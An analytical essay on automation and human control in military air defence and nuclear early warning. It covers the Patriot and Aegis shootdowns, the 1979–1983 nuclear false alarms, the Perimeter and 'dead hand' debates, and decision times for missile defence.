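The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found problems beyond the crews' actions. The coded radio signal meant to identify friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust the software. This approach made sense against heavy missile attacks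 but not in the war they were fighting.

The panel's figures help to explain why. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The panel counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so the two wrongful shootings amount to about 1 in 20,000 flights. But by Hawley's count Patriot fired on only 11 targets, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were friendly.

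Both rates are correct, but a crew deciding whether to fire needs the second. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles and the software had made the same two mistakes, about one engagement in 450 would have been wrong, and a crew could reasonably have trusted the software. With nine missiles, nearly one engagement in five was wrong, although the software was no worse at telling friend from foe. A crew should therefore trust an alarm less when real attacks are rare, but in the first days of a war it may not know how rare they are. The figures also leave out any false alarms that crews recognised in time, so they don't measure how much human supervision helped.

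The panel wanted more control for operators and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army later taught crews to question the system's output. As of 2017, however, Hawley still thought their training was too short, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script. In his experience, officials would declare a system under human control if it had little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". But he thinks automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, and he warns that operators who distrust it too much would be overwhelmed.

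### USS Vincennes, 1988: right data, wrong report

An earlier accident is the best evidence that the people operating an air defence are not always safer than its automation. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian fighters. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

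The ship's combat system, Aegis, could automate much of the work from tracking to firing, but in this case the captain made the decision to fire. Because Aegis recorded its data on tape, the official inquiry could compare that data with what the crew reported. The table is based on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

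| | What Aegis held | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Descending in the last half-minute or so before the decision |
| Speed | About 380 knots near the end, after a gradual rise | Increasing; 445 knots in the ship's later report |
| Transponder signal | Mode III, which any aircraft may use | Also Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
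| Position | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles off its centre line | Off the usual path and turning to attack |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing, because Aegis could not determine it | F-14 |

The mistaken F-14 label probably came from a wrong setting. An operator reading an aircraft's transponder had to set the distance from which the receiver would accept replies, and this setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The operator left it set near the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so he may well have picked up a military aircraft parked on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the label remained in use.

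The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending while his own display must have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that, under stress, he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. The inquiry also thought he might have read out the aircraft's shrinking distance as its altitude. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the display in front of him. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time.

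Another possible cause is the software. Aegis changed the airliner's track number early in the flight. According to a later reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Ann Dotterway, the system gave the old number to a distant American aircraft that was coming in to land, so crew members who called up that number would have seen a descending plane. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up on the data link between ships, but its timeline shows one operator calling up the old number for five seconds about two minutes before launch, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. This makes Dotterway's account more plausible but doesn't prove it.

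The inquiry's reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship from a military airfield and ignoring warnings during a gun battle. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He also knew that waiting could be dangerous, since an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark the year before.

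*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the case as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's advice, and states that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner". The inquiry does not support this. Aegis had accurate measurements that were consistent with an airliner, but it did not identify the aircraft, so the crew had no identification to reject. An operator had entered the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy" when it first crossed the coast.

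The investigators concluded only that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied solely on the system's data. Whether a fully automatic ship would have fired on Flight 655 depends on its instructions. It would not have fired if programmed to shoot only at descending aircraft, but even with accurate radar it would have destroyed the plane if programmed to shoot at any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles and ignored repeated warnings.

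Some people nearby did judge correctly. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away, decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship and was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. Two of his crew took it for a pilgrimage flight. On Vincennes, one officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and her captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. People with different views of the same aircraft had reached different conclusions, as defenders of human judgement would hope, but nobody with doubts stopped the launch.

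### USS Gettysburg, 2024: friendly jets taken for missiles

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 and nearly hit a second, though this time nobody died. The jets came from USS Harry S. Truman, the carrier Gettysburg was escorting. They appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

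The strike group had been in the Red Sea for only a week. Hours earlier, it had launched its first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and they had responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew therefore had good reason to expect missiles.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to people and organisation. Gettysburg had too few chances to train with the rest of the group, the group lacked cohesion, and sailors on the cruiser did not challenge the decision forcefully enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the investigation found rushed training and a long pattern of equipment failures. The Navy later spent $55 million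 correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

Automation probably mattered at the identification stage rather than at launch. The Navy's summary describes a crew acting on a wrong identification and does not mention an automatic launch. Equipment that had reliably labelled the jets as friendly would have left the crew much less to guess. In kill chain terms, the error occurred at the fix step, and the crew acted on it although they had the authority to refuse.

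### Decisions made years before the accident

Inquiries tend to concentrate on the last few minutes before an accident. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the Vincennes report and none to RCA, the company that built Aegis. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that such accidents often result from how armed forces buy software. They usually follow a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors write the program, and its users try it out near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

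In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, pressed for the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His superiors refused, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper during combat. By Jaffe's account, the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. After the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 people, Admiral Crowe recommended examining much the same display feature.

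Tests also missed problems, or found ones that nobody fixed. Crews in Aegis trials could often guess the timing and direction of the mock attack. Operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected this nor taught operators about it.

Ding contrasts these cases with the 2021 airlift from Kabul, which the US Air Force planned with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. When the surge of flights overloaded the program, developers worked with its users and deployed several fixes within 12 hours. He concludes that early and continuous feedback from users makes accidents less likely.

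Ding is persuasive about the display and the known Patriot faults, which more training could not have removed. His general claim is harder to establish. He chose three of his four cases because accidents had happened, and the fourth, the only success, is a planning tool that did not fire at anything. Waterfall development also produced the Patriots that stopped nine missiles in 2003. In the Dhahran case, feedback from users had reached the programmers, who released a fix within five days. The Army then sent out a vague warning and was slow to deliver the tape containing the fix.

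Frequent updates also weaken the evidence from earlier tests. Ding accepts that continuous updating may be unsuitable for the most dangerous systems, such as nuclear command. Users can still help design a display years before anyone relies on it, and this does not require changing the program every week once it is in service.

### Kinds of failure

These accidents were exceptions among many uneventful encounters. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in the week ending 13 July 1988, and US warships were watching much of the same airspace. The failures below occurred in the rare cases where a real attack was under way or seemed likely, and several accidents involved more than one type of failure.

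| Kind of failure | What happened | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Patriot's software took a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile; Gettysburg's crew took jets for cruise missiles | Reliable transponder signals, and a second opinion from another unit's radar |
| Failure to act | The battery at Dhahran looked for the Scud in the wrong place and did not fire | A restart every few hours, or a warning that said how long was too long |
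| Misread display | A sailor on Vincennes reported a climbing airliner as descending | A climb-or-descend indicator, or a glance at the next console |
| Wrong setting | An operator on Vincennes left the transponder receiver set to the airport; an officer in Iraq readied launchers that were in automatic mode | A setting that follows the aircraft, and a clear sign that "ready" would mean "fire" |
| Conditions unlike the tests | Patriot ran for days instead of hours in 1991, and worked among thousands of friendly flights in 2003; the Navy's identification tools, designed for the open ocean, had to work beside a busy airport | Trials that copied how and where crews would really use the system |

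## What do nuclear false alarms show about automatic retaliation?

No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so every warning of such an attack has been false. Officers who watch for one have the same problem as the Patriot crews in Iraq, who had to decide whether to believe an alarm when real attacks were rare. But a mistake by these officers could kill millions of people. Armed forces could have a machine order a launch as soon as sensors report an attack, or only after nuclear weapons have exploded and the country's leaders no longer answer. False alarms matter much more in the first case.

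### The minutes that launch on warning leaves

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Governments consider it because an attack could destroy missiles in their silos and the command posts that would order their launch.

Intercontinental missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive (Senators Hart and Goldwater, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980), and missiles from submarines can arrive sooner. From the 1970s, satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors gave the United States 25 to 30 minutes of warning, but radars needed several more minutes to confirm a launch, officers had to confer, and any order had to reach the missile crews. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide,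 according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, analysed the data from all the sensors. It sent the results to the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's main and reserve command centres. These three posts also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars. If something looked threatening, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. They could then bring in senior commanders for a "threat assessment conference", and finally the president for a "missile attack conference". No missile attack conference had been held by the time Hart and Goldwater reported.

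### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow fed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly what had gone wrong, although newspapers had reported that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

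Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memo, released with its cover notes as *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but within a minute officers had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. They judged the alarm false in under six minutes, and nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

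Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, and other accounts are more worrying. In another posting, the National Security Archive reported that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Kimball (2019) wrote for the Arms Control Association that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown's memo contradicts this.

Sources also disagree about which alarm woke Brzezinski at three in the morning. The National Security Archive dated the call to this incident, while Kimball dated it to the one in June 1980. Brzezinski's military assistant told him that 250 missiles were on their way, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

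In November 1979, NORAD's display clearly showed a mass attack, but the satellites and radars had detected no missiles. An automatic system that relied on the display alone would probably have launched, while one that also required detection by the satellites and radars would not have.

NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but officials refused for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force installed a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981).

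### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display went blank, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Several minutes later the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

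NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip was randomly changing some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff couldn't see the mistake because they had no display of what they were sending.

Officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible sequence, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Hart and Goldwater argued that the system had worked, since people had caught the machine's mistake, and denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the false alarms of this period.

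Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, was also less impressed with the officers. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023), he reconstructed the night minute by minute and found no good reason why it took 32 minutes to end the last conference call. The Pentagon's duty officer brought in senior commanders after everyone had reportedly agreed that the data were false, and an airborne command post in the Pacific then took off. On 6 June NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running its computers in the same configuration. The Strategic Air Command again ordered crews to start their engines, and ended its alert only 13 minutes after the conference call had finished. Podvig thinks the officers were following checklists that gave them no way to say that they distrusted the display. He concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little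 if the procedures are based on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute.

Podvig's criticism is fair, as the order to start engines shows. The controller had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack, so this step was close to automatic even though a person carried it out. It went wrong twice in four days but did little harm, because crews can switch engines off again. Nobody could have called back missiles launched under the same rule.

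Software could have made the same comparisons as the officers. NORAD later added programs to check that outgoing messages matched the data behind them, and the Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data under most conditions. But a programmer has to think of a fault before writing a test for it, and the officers recognised this one without having planned for it. The diagnosis may also have been incomplete. NORAD could not make the chip fail again in later tests, and Podvig points out that a chip writing twos doesn't explain why a display had shown 9,000 missiles on 28 May.

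### September 1983: sunlight mistaken for missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the Soviet centre that ran the early-warning satellites. Its computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. The satellite system had been in formal service for only nine months. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and the crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software.

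Petrov reported that the alarm was false. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives his reasons. The satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch, a surprise attack seemed unlikely, and he knew the new system might be unreliable. He also thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with so few missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* puts the number at five and adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual.

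Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* suggests that engineers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep out background sunlight, but that the angle let in far more of it that night. The Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite with a different view as a backup the following year.

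A machine programmed to launch on a satellite warning would probably have fired, because the computer had classified the signals as an attack. Programmers could have made it ignore attacks by only five missiles, as Petrov did. But that rule wouldn't have helped in the American cases, where the screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. An enemy who learned of the rule could also have attacked the Soviet leadership with four missiles.

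Soviet procedure did not allow launch on an alarm alone. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until leaders issued what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the communication channels. Leaders would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig thinks that if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, Petrov's superiors would probably have recognised it as false anyway, and at most would have issued the preliminary command. So Petrov probably did not single-handedly prevent a nuclear war, although he made the right call under great pressure.

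Podvig also describes a mid-1970s malfunction that sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one put its unit on alert; the others recognised the order as a mistake. If all thirty had run the same software, they would probably all have complied.

### Why an alarm is probably false

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Over a million days, the detector will catch about 9.9 of 10 attacks and give about 100 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 9.9 ÷ 109.9, or about 9 per cent.

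These figures are invented, and the American system gave serious alarms far more often. By Hart and Goldwater's count, officers held 147 conference calls about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980. Four alarms, or about one every 137 days, led to a threat assessment conference. Besides the simulated attack and the faulty chip, the causes were a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch with an unusual flight path.

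The table varies the assumptions but always uses detectors that catch 99 per cent of attacks.

| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Days with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Ordinary day, false alarms as in 1979–80 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 137 | 0.14% |
| Ordinary day, two independent detectors both report an attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 99.9% |
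| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Severe crisis, false alarms as in 1979–80 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 137 | 58% |

A second detector greatly reduces the risk of a false alarm if its errors are independent of the first one's. For this reason, the United States uses both satellites, which detect heat, and radars, which detect solid objects. But the faults of 1979 and 1980 were in the computers that combined the data or passed them on. An automatic retaliation system connected at that point would have received a common-mode error, a false report that seemed to come from the whole network.

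An alarm is much more likely to be real when war is close, so the crisis figures could be used to defend automatic launch. But they depend on the 1 in 100 estimate, which somebody has to supply by judging what the enemy intends, because no satellite can measure that. Even with that estimate, about four in ten alarms would be false if false alarms occurred as often as in 1979–80.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s because its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them or cut them off from their forces before they could respond. Its command rockets could send launch orders directly to missile silos, bypassing the usual chain of command. In Podvig's account, a reserve command post could use it only if three conditions held:

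1. The leadership had already issued the preliminary command.
2. The post had confirmation of nuclear explosions.
3. The post had established the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

A satellite alarm like Petrov's could not have met these conditions. Perimeter was therefore much safer against false alarms than a system that launches on warning. It would still be vulnerable to a single event that met the last two conditions, such as an accidental nuclear explosion that destroyed the central command post during a crisis.

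Experts disagree about what happened next. In the version known as the "Dead Hand", a machine would have issued the launch order once all the conditions held. The National Security Archive, drawing on the journalist David Hoffman's history, described Perimeter as semi-automatic, with a few officers in a deep bunker launching the command rockets. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that officials discussed a fully automatic mode, to be switched on in a dangerous period after notifying the adversary. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated this way. It is unknown how much freedom the officers had to refuse. The nuclear expert Bruce Blair was uneasy that, even with officers present, control of the launch would rest with so few people and involve so much automation.

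A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said an improved Perimeter is still working. Russia's policy on responding to warnings may also have changed. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and in 2024 the government extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may have written this partly to keep its adversaries guessing, and he sees no sign that it has abandoned the older practice of waiting.

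### Should the United States build a "dead hand"?

A system like Perimeter could make accidental war less likely. Leaders who know that their country can retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so they can wait to see whether the alarm is false. Soviet planners expected only about 15 per cent of their mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

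This is a good argument for weapons and command posts that can survive an attack, but a weaker one for automation. If officers in a bunker can still give the order, leaders can wait without handing the decision to a machine. Automating that order helps only if the officers might die or refuse to give it.

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed going further than Perimeter. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave a president with six minutes or less. They suggested that the president could choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. It would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat, so it would not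 have to wait for explosions.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could make its forces more likely to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could deploy weapons close to its adversaries so that those countries would face the same time pressure and agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that AI fails often and cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program can learn the board game Go. They mainly wanted to persuade the government that decision time was running out, and cared less about which option it chose.

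O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the time leaders have to decide had changed less than others had claimed. Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long distance, so it gives leaders more time, although its target is harder to predict. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach Washington with little warning, but O'Brien pointed out that this had been true for decades.

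O'Brien also doubted that the AI would have usable data. An adversary would try to deceive the sensors before a war and destroy them once it began. In Go, by contrast, both players can see every piece on the board. A president would also struggle with missing and contradictory reports, but O'Brien saw no evidence that a computer would do better. He preferred mobile command posts, backup communications, submarine captains carrying sealed orders and the ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight.

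O'Brien is more convincing about the remedy than about the threat. Washington has long been vulnerable to cruise missiles, but that is no reason to accept the vulnerability. Still, a machine that launches on warning is a poor solution, because errors like those of 1979, 1980 and 1983 could trigger it. Lowther and McGiffin's own first alternative, forces that can survive an attack, would reduce the time pressure without that danger.

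### Are automated threats more credible?

Automation might also help a country before a war by making its threats more believable. An adversary that could fire back may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear exchange. If a machine will launch regardless, the leader can't back down. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in 2025 with survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia, with a nuclear threat that relied on an automated launch system in only some versions. They found that automation could make the threat more credible and increase willingness to back down.

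Surveying real politicians makes the result more informative than surveying the public alone, but answering questions about an imaginary crisis is very different from risking a nuclear war. The effect also depends on the adversary knowing about the automation and believing that it works, which may be why Soviet officials considered announcing when they had switched on the automatic mode. Such a threat is credible because leaders cannot back down, but Schwartz and Horowitz recognise that this also makes it dangerous, since leaders cannot correct a false alarm either.

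### What governments have promised

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, in differing terms. The United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment in 2022, which also covers actions critical to informing a decision. China followed in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

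A promise that people will make nuclear decisions does not cover the warning system they rely on. As Podvig notes, people already make these decisions using computer-processed information, and an officer may not be able to check an AI's assessment by phoning NORAD if nobody there knows how the AI reached it.

The promises are also vague about when a person has to decide. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, a president would choose every response in advance, which a government could call human control. A pledge would rule out such a system only if it required a person to decide after the alarm, with the authority to judge it false.

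## Why is automation most wanted, and least tested, at the start of a war?

Keeping people in charge of nuclear retaliation has few drawbacks if the weapons can survive an attack, because retaliation can be delayed. Much of the fighting in a war is more urgent. A missile that a battery fails to shoot down lands within minutes, and a bomber that escapes the first strike may reach its own target that evening. The pressure to act quickly peaks in the first hours, when armed forces have the strongest reasons to let machines act without human approval and the least evidence of how well those machines will work.

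### The case for speed

Suppose 300 drones and missiles reach a city within ten minutes. If an officer needs 20 seconds to look at each one and approve a shot, the approvals take 100 minutes of work, so the defenders need ten officers who never pause or pick the same target. They would need 50 officers for a salvo of 1,500. Software can divide up the targets in a fraction of a second.

Early in a war, an enemy will try to jam radio links, cut cables and destroy headquarters, and nobody can approve a shot if the request doesn't arrive. A drone that depends on a pilot's signal is useless once the signal is gone. In Ukraine, both sides have responded by fitting some small drones with software that can complete an attack after the link drops.

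Speed also helps whoever strikes first. On the first morning of the 1967 war, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Aircraft and missile launchers are easiest to hit before they disperse, so a force that can get through its target list in an hour gains more than one that needs a day. Simonetti and Tripodi expect attackers to move so fast that defenders cannot understand what is happening and respond before the next strike.

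Some strategists call fighting at this pace "hyperwar." According to the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, the retired Marine general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain defined it in 2017 as conflict with almost no human decision-making.

A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, explains why a country might feel forced to automate military decisions. AI can cut the time needed to observe a situation and make sense of it to almost nothing, but the whole decision cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An enemy that lets the machine decide would act orders of magnitude faster, so human review could be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage".

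The essay makes large exceptions to this argument. It would keep people in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics, personnel and other work where judgement and context matter. It opposes rushing into full autonomy for lethal decisions, and it wants rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones. Its best evidence comes from computer networks. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it fell from a year in about 2021 to a day in 2026. A defender who waits for a person to approve each repair may well be attacked before the flaw is fixed.

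But administrators can try a repair on a spare machine first, and they can usually undo it if it goes wrong, while commanders can do neither with a missile strike. The essay concedes that there isn't yet enough evidence to trust most of the autonomous systems that armed forces are fielding or considering.

Making a decision much faster also doesn't always make the attack much faster. If a cruise missile flies for an hour, an officer who spends two minutes checking the target adds about 3 per cent to the time the strike takes. Approval is a serious handicap only when it takes up much of the time available, as when a battery has a minute to stop an incoming missile.

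### What armed forces don't know on the first day

Parnas's objection to SDI, that the war itself would be the first real test, applies in a milder form to any system that armed forces plan to use in large numbers. An exercise can test one battery or a few dozen drones, but not how thousands of weapons will behave together against an enemy who is shooting back. The Pentagon has also reorganised the independent office that looks for such problems. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, GAO found in 2026 that the reorganisation raised the chance of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings, though it had no confirmed case.

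Opening strikes rely on target files that staff compiled in peacetime, and a building that was a barracks when an analyst identified it may since have become a clinic. Suppose that 1 in 200 listed sites changes use each year, and that staff last checked each file four years ago. About 2 per cent of the files would then be wrong. A force that strikes one site a week can recheck each file first, but one that strikes 1,000 sites on the first day would hit about 20 that have changed use unless somebody rechecked all the files beforehand.

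The enemy will also have saved some of its deceptions for wartime. In peacetime, armed forces avoid using certain radar settings and jamming techniques, known as wartime reserve modes, so that opponents can't record them and prepare. Software trained on peacetime recordings won't have been trained on these modes. Human operators won't have seen them either, but they may notice that something is odd and hold fire.

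It may not even be clear that a war has begun. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes two American cases. In December 2023 drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. The following month an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, just as a friendly drone was returning. The defenders did not fire, and three soldiers died. An automatic defence might have saved them, or it might have shot down the friendly drone.

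Errors at this stage are hard to repair. Because so many strikes happen at once, even a low error rate produces many mistaken strikes before anyone has assessed the first. Leaders may still hope to negotiate, and a strike that kills hundreds of civilians, or the one official who could have agreed to a ceasefire, can make that impossible. Cutting the enemy's communications can also make the fighting harder to end, since enemy leaders may then be unable to call off their forces.

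Most of these problems shrink as a war goes on. Crews learn the enemy's tricks, engineers correct the software, and investigators find out which files were wrong. A cautious force would therefore start with more human checks and remove some as evidence came in. But commanders are under pressure to start with fewer checks and add more later, because there are military reasons for acting fast.

### How many seconds missile defence can spare

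Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, is an extreme case of this conflict. The order calls for interceptors in space that can hit missiles during the boost phase, while their rocket motors are still burning. A missile is then easy to see and hasn't yet released its warheads and decoys. For current intercontinental missiles, the boost phase lasts three to five minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

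Much of that time passes before anyone can shoot. The physicists estimate that a defence could not calculate where to aim until about 65 seconds after a liquid-fuelled missile is launched, or 45 seconds for a solid-fuelled one. In their model of two North Korean missiles, an interceptor protecting the whole continental United States would have to hit the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 within about 260 seconds of launch and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 within 145. That leaves the interceptor at most 195 seconds to reach the first and 100 to reach the second.

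Even these figures assume that interceptors fire "almost automatically", leaving nobody time to ask whether the launch is really an attack. Allowing 30 seconds for that question would shorten the reach of a fast interceptor, based on a drone or aircraft, by about 120 kilometres against the Hwasong-15. Against a Hwasong-18 heading for Boston from north-central North Korea, the physicists found no position for such interceptors that would be both safe and effective, even with no decision time. They acknowledge that better sensors and machine learning might save some seconds, so automating launch detection could give a person more time to decide.

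Interceptors in orbit can pass directly over the launch site, but each satellite spends most of its time somewhere else. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculated how many a defence would need. Their model depends heavily on the release time, which runs from the missile's launch to the moment the interceptor sets off and includes any time for a human decision. If *b* is the missile's burn time, *r* the release time and *v* the interceptor's speed, an interceptor can reach targets up to *v* × (*b* − *r*) away. The number of satellites rises with the inverse square of that distance. In simplified form:

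*N* = 4 × *n* × *R*² × sin *L* / (*v* × (*b* − *r*))²

Here *n* is the number of missiles launched together, *R* is the Earth's radius and *L* is the northernmost latitude to cover. The table applies this to one of their cases, in which North Korea launches four missiles together, each missile burns for 100 seconds, and the interceptors travel at 4 kilometres a second.

| Release time (seconds) | Time left to reach the missile (seconds) | Reach (kilometres) | Interceptors needed |
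|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 85 | 340 | about 3,800 |
| 30 | 70 | 280 | about 5,600 |
| 45 | 55 | 220 | about 9,100 |

An extra 30 seconds more than doubles the number of satellites needed, which creates a strong financial reason to leave people out of the decision. This is a deliberately hard case, and North Korea may not be able to build a missile that burns so fast. Against Russia's slower Sarmat, for which the model allows 345 seconds, going from 30 to 45 seconds adds only about 10 per cent to the number of satellites. But intercepting the Sarmat that late would let most of its warheads escape.

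Stein and colleagues write that a release time of 15 seconds would leave "functionally no decision time". The system might attack a peaceful space launch or a research rocket. An enemy could also use up the interceptors by regularly launching cheap, unarmed rockets that look like missiles.

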